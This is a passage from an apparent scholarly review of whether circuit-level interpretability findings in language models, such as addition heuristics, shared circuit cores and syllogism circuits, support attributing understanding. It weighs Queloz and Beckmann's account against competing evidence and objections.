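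Other results also suggest a shared core. Eleven connections appeared in all the circuits from twenty searches, although unrelated selections of the same size would almost never share even one. Those eleven alone were enough for more than 90% accuracy. Three of them form a path from the input through an early MLP and a late attention head to the output, and this path alone reached 86.7%.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the model can do without any one of the core's three connections. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing.

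They did find circuits that worked without the core when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. But within each order, the correct name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by copying the name in that position without detecting which name the sentence repeats. If that is how these circuits work, they are narrower than a circuit that handles both orders and are poor examples of an alternative sound mechanism.

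Two circuits with different wiring may also perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, in which a model that has seen A B C D should follow a later A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. Circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found for one frequency group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models on a task whose two rules did depend on different components, and their tests detected the difference.

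Inferring a common mechanism from a large overlap in components is also a mistake. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in several models. In the Gemma-2 models, the components found by one search method overlapped by at least 62% between any two tasks. They were identical for Boolean logic and the task with two names, even though those tasks call for different reasoning. A list of components therefore cannot show whether a model's ability to add and its ability to explain addition depend on the same mechanism.

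Queloz and Beckmann's logical point doesn't depend on the GPT-2 experiments, because Llama can also reach answers about months another way, sound or not, when researchers disable its addition neurons. But a known circuit is no reason to trust answers it didn't produce. When that circuit stays inactive, researchers should look for another before deciding whether the model understands.

### When a heuristic contributes

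A pupil solves word problems by adding whenever she sees "more". When told that Ana has five apples, two more than Ben, she says Ben has seven, but he has three. Her teacher can reasonably conclude that she doesn't understand the problem. Queloz and Beckmann warn against concluding the same about a model just because a heuristic contributes to its answers. They call this inference the heuristic exclusion fallacy. It is a mistake because a heuristic that is unreliable alone can be part of a sound combination.

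Claude's addition is such a combination, because neither the estimate nor the last digit is enough on its own to identify the sum. But the warning does not apply to every heuristic. Queloz and Beckmann describe work by Eshuijs and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Some actors' names appeared mainly in positive or mainly in negative reviews, and the model used the names as a shortcut. Replacing a name with one that had the opposite association often reversed the model's classification.

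In Claude's addition, the last digit corrects the error in the estimate, but in the film reviews nothing reliably corrects a misleading name. Researchers can test whether heuristics correct each other's errors by making one give the wrong signal and checking whether other mechanisms compensate. Without such a test, calling a group of heuristics a sound combination would only mean that the answers are usually right.

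### Logical form and plausibility

Language models' judgments of logical validity seem to show deep understanding that only weakly influences their answers. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and its validity depends only on its form. "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" sounds absurd but is valid if any apples exist. Language models are more likely to accept valid arguments when the conclusions are true. Queloz and Beckmann attribute this to mechanisms that respond to plausibility and outweigh a correct logical circuit.

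*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes the circuit GPT-2 Medium uses to complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Some attention heads raise B's score because B followed "A are" in the first premise. Other heads detect that B occurs twice, and another lowers B's score. Later heads carry C to the end of the sentence, where it becomes the answer. When the terms were letters, this circuit alone restored the model's original performance, and removing it made the model worse.

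Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. The circuit was still sufficient when the premises were true, as in "all men are humans" and "all humans are mortal". When the premises were false, as in "all pilots are people" and "all people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but no longer sufficient.

This result does not fit Queloz and Beckmann's explanation well. If other heads had merely outweighed a correct circuit, isolating that circuit should have restored or improved the model's performance. Instead, the model seems to rely on some of the other heads when the premises are false. Kim and colleagues do have evidence that knowledge about the words interferes. Changing the first term, which should not affect the choice between the other two, made almost no difference with letters but a large difference with words.

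It is also doubtful whether the circuit follows a logical rule. Suppressing a repeated term and choosing the remaining one could turn "All A are B; all C are B" into "all A are C", which does not follow. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, 15 in all, so their results do not show whether the circuit would make this mistake. The model reached 60% accuracy on only four of the forms, and its accuracy on one was just 4%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the mechanism does not involve general, abstract logical principles.

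Queloz and Beckmann also credit the circuit to Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, but that paper did not identify a circuit. It used probes to find layers with information about validity, then pushed the activations there towards those that accompany correct judgments. This raised one small Llama model's accuracy from 58% to 74% and greatly reduced the influence of plausibility. For another, Valentino and colleagues first estimated whether each argument was valid by comparing its activations with labelled examples, then pushed the model towards that estimate. Accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. The activations therefore contain useful information about validity that the model's answers do not fully reflect. But the labelled examples may have supplied part of the skill, so the improvement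 does not prove that the model already contained a sound procedure.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) offer a different explanation in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They tested ten models, including Qwen2.5-32B, whose accuracy is given below.

| Argument | Conclusion | Answering at once | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 99% |
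| Valid | False | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid | True | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid | False | 98% | 100% |

A conclusion that suggests the wrong answer lowers the model's score by about 35 percentage points on average when the model answers immediately, and by about 10 when it writes out its reasoning first.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models represent the difference between "valid" and "invalid" similarly to the difference between "true" and "false". Pushing a model's internal state towards "true" could make it call an invalid argument valid. Models that represented the two differences more similarly also showed more bias. On this explanation, the model errs because its representation of validity is partly a representation of plausibility, not because a competing mechanism overrides a correct verdict. Its understanding therefore lacks depth as well as hold.

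The evidence does not yet show which of the two explanations is correct. Bertolazzi and colleagues' interventions worked in late layers, so a sound procedure could have produced a verdict on validity in earlier layers, which later layers mixed with plausibility. Finding an earlier state that represents validity independently of plausibility and affects the answer would support Queloz and Beckmann. The improvement with written reasoning fits both explanations, since extra steps could strengthen a sound procedure or let the model use a different one.

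### Separate skills or partial understanding

Abilities are integrated when they depend on a common or coordinated basis. If a model can add and can explain addition, but the two abilities are not integrated, one possible conclusion is that it has two separate skills and does not understand addition.

There is a good argument for this verdict. Many philosophers start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together. A pupil might memorise a method for sums, an explanation of carrying and a list of common mistakes without ever connecting them. If she learned that her method was wrong, she would have no reason to check her explanation. She might pass an exam on each topic, but she would not see how the topics fit together.

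However, Hills's six abilities do not include integration, and people often do something one way and explain it another. For example, someone may recall 7 × 8 from memory but explain the answer by a calculation. If a system could reliably add, explain, diagnose mistakes and answer what-if questions in every relevant case, its use of several circuits would be a strange reason to deny that it understood addition. Anyone who requires a single circuit would also have to explain why the number of circuits matters when it makes no difference to what the system can do.

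Queloz and Beckmann instead attribute understanding with respect to a particular ability, across a stated range of cases and under stated conditions, such as whether the model can write out its reasoning. Claude might understand two-digit addition with respect to calculating, but its ability to explain addition would need separate evidence. Users can learn from such a verdict what they can trust the model to do, which they couldn't learn from a simple yes or no.

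One objection is that this reduces understanding to competence. If a model understands everything it does well, saying that it "understands" seems to add nothing to a list of its successes.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores past observations and scores 83% on a test. EQUATION uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and scores only 76% because it ignores air resistance. LOOK-UP understands falling objects better if understanding is equated with test performance, but someone who cares about how a system works internally would choose EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. The review does not choose between these views.

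Queloz and Beckmann can reply that they require the right kind of internal basis as well as correct answers. A stored list of observations for whole seconds does not use the relation between time and distance, so it cannot give the distance for 2.5 seconds, which the formula gives as about 31 metres. Their account therefore separates competence that should extend to new cases from competence that depends on stored answers or on a shortcut such as actors' names.

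The reply answers only part of the objection. A pocket calculator has a general procedure for addition, always uses it, and nothing overrides it. Under Queloz and Beckmann's definition, it would therefore have deep understanding and a firm hold, at least of calculating. They could accept this as a very narrow attribution, but most people would say that the calculator does not understand addition at all. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove's point about narrow success explains why. The right internal basis is therefore not enough without a range of abilities.

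Those abilities do not have to share one mechanism, but they should affect one another where the subject requires it. Researchers can test this by changing one ability and checking whether the others change to match. In one such test, training GPT-3.5 to apply unfamiliar functions also enabled it to define and invert some of them. This is evidence that the abilities are integrated, even though nobody knows which circuits were responsible.

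Coordination can also develop after the separate abilities. Queloz and Beckmann report that Venhoff and colleagues (2026) broke down a reasoning model's written work into moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. The earlier model it was trained from already had activity patterns for these moves. A simple classifier that chose the next move and adjusted the earlier model's activations closed most of the gap between the two models. The earlier model had mainly lacked control over when to make each move.

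A model that used its knowledge of rhyme to check and correct its own poems would have more than separate skills, even if it wrote and checked them with different circuits. Until tests show this kind of coordination, saying which abilities a model has is more accurate than saying simply that it understands, because "understands" alone leads people to expect the other abilities too.
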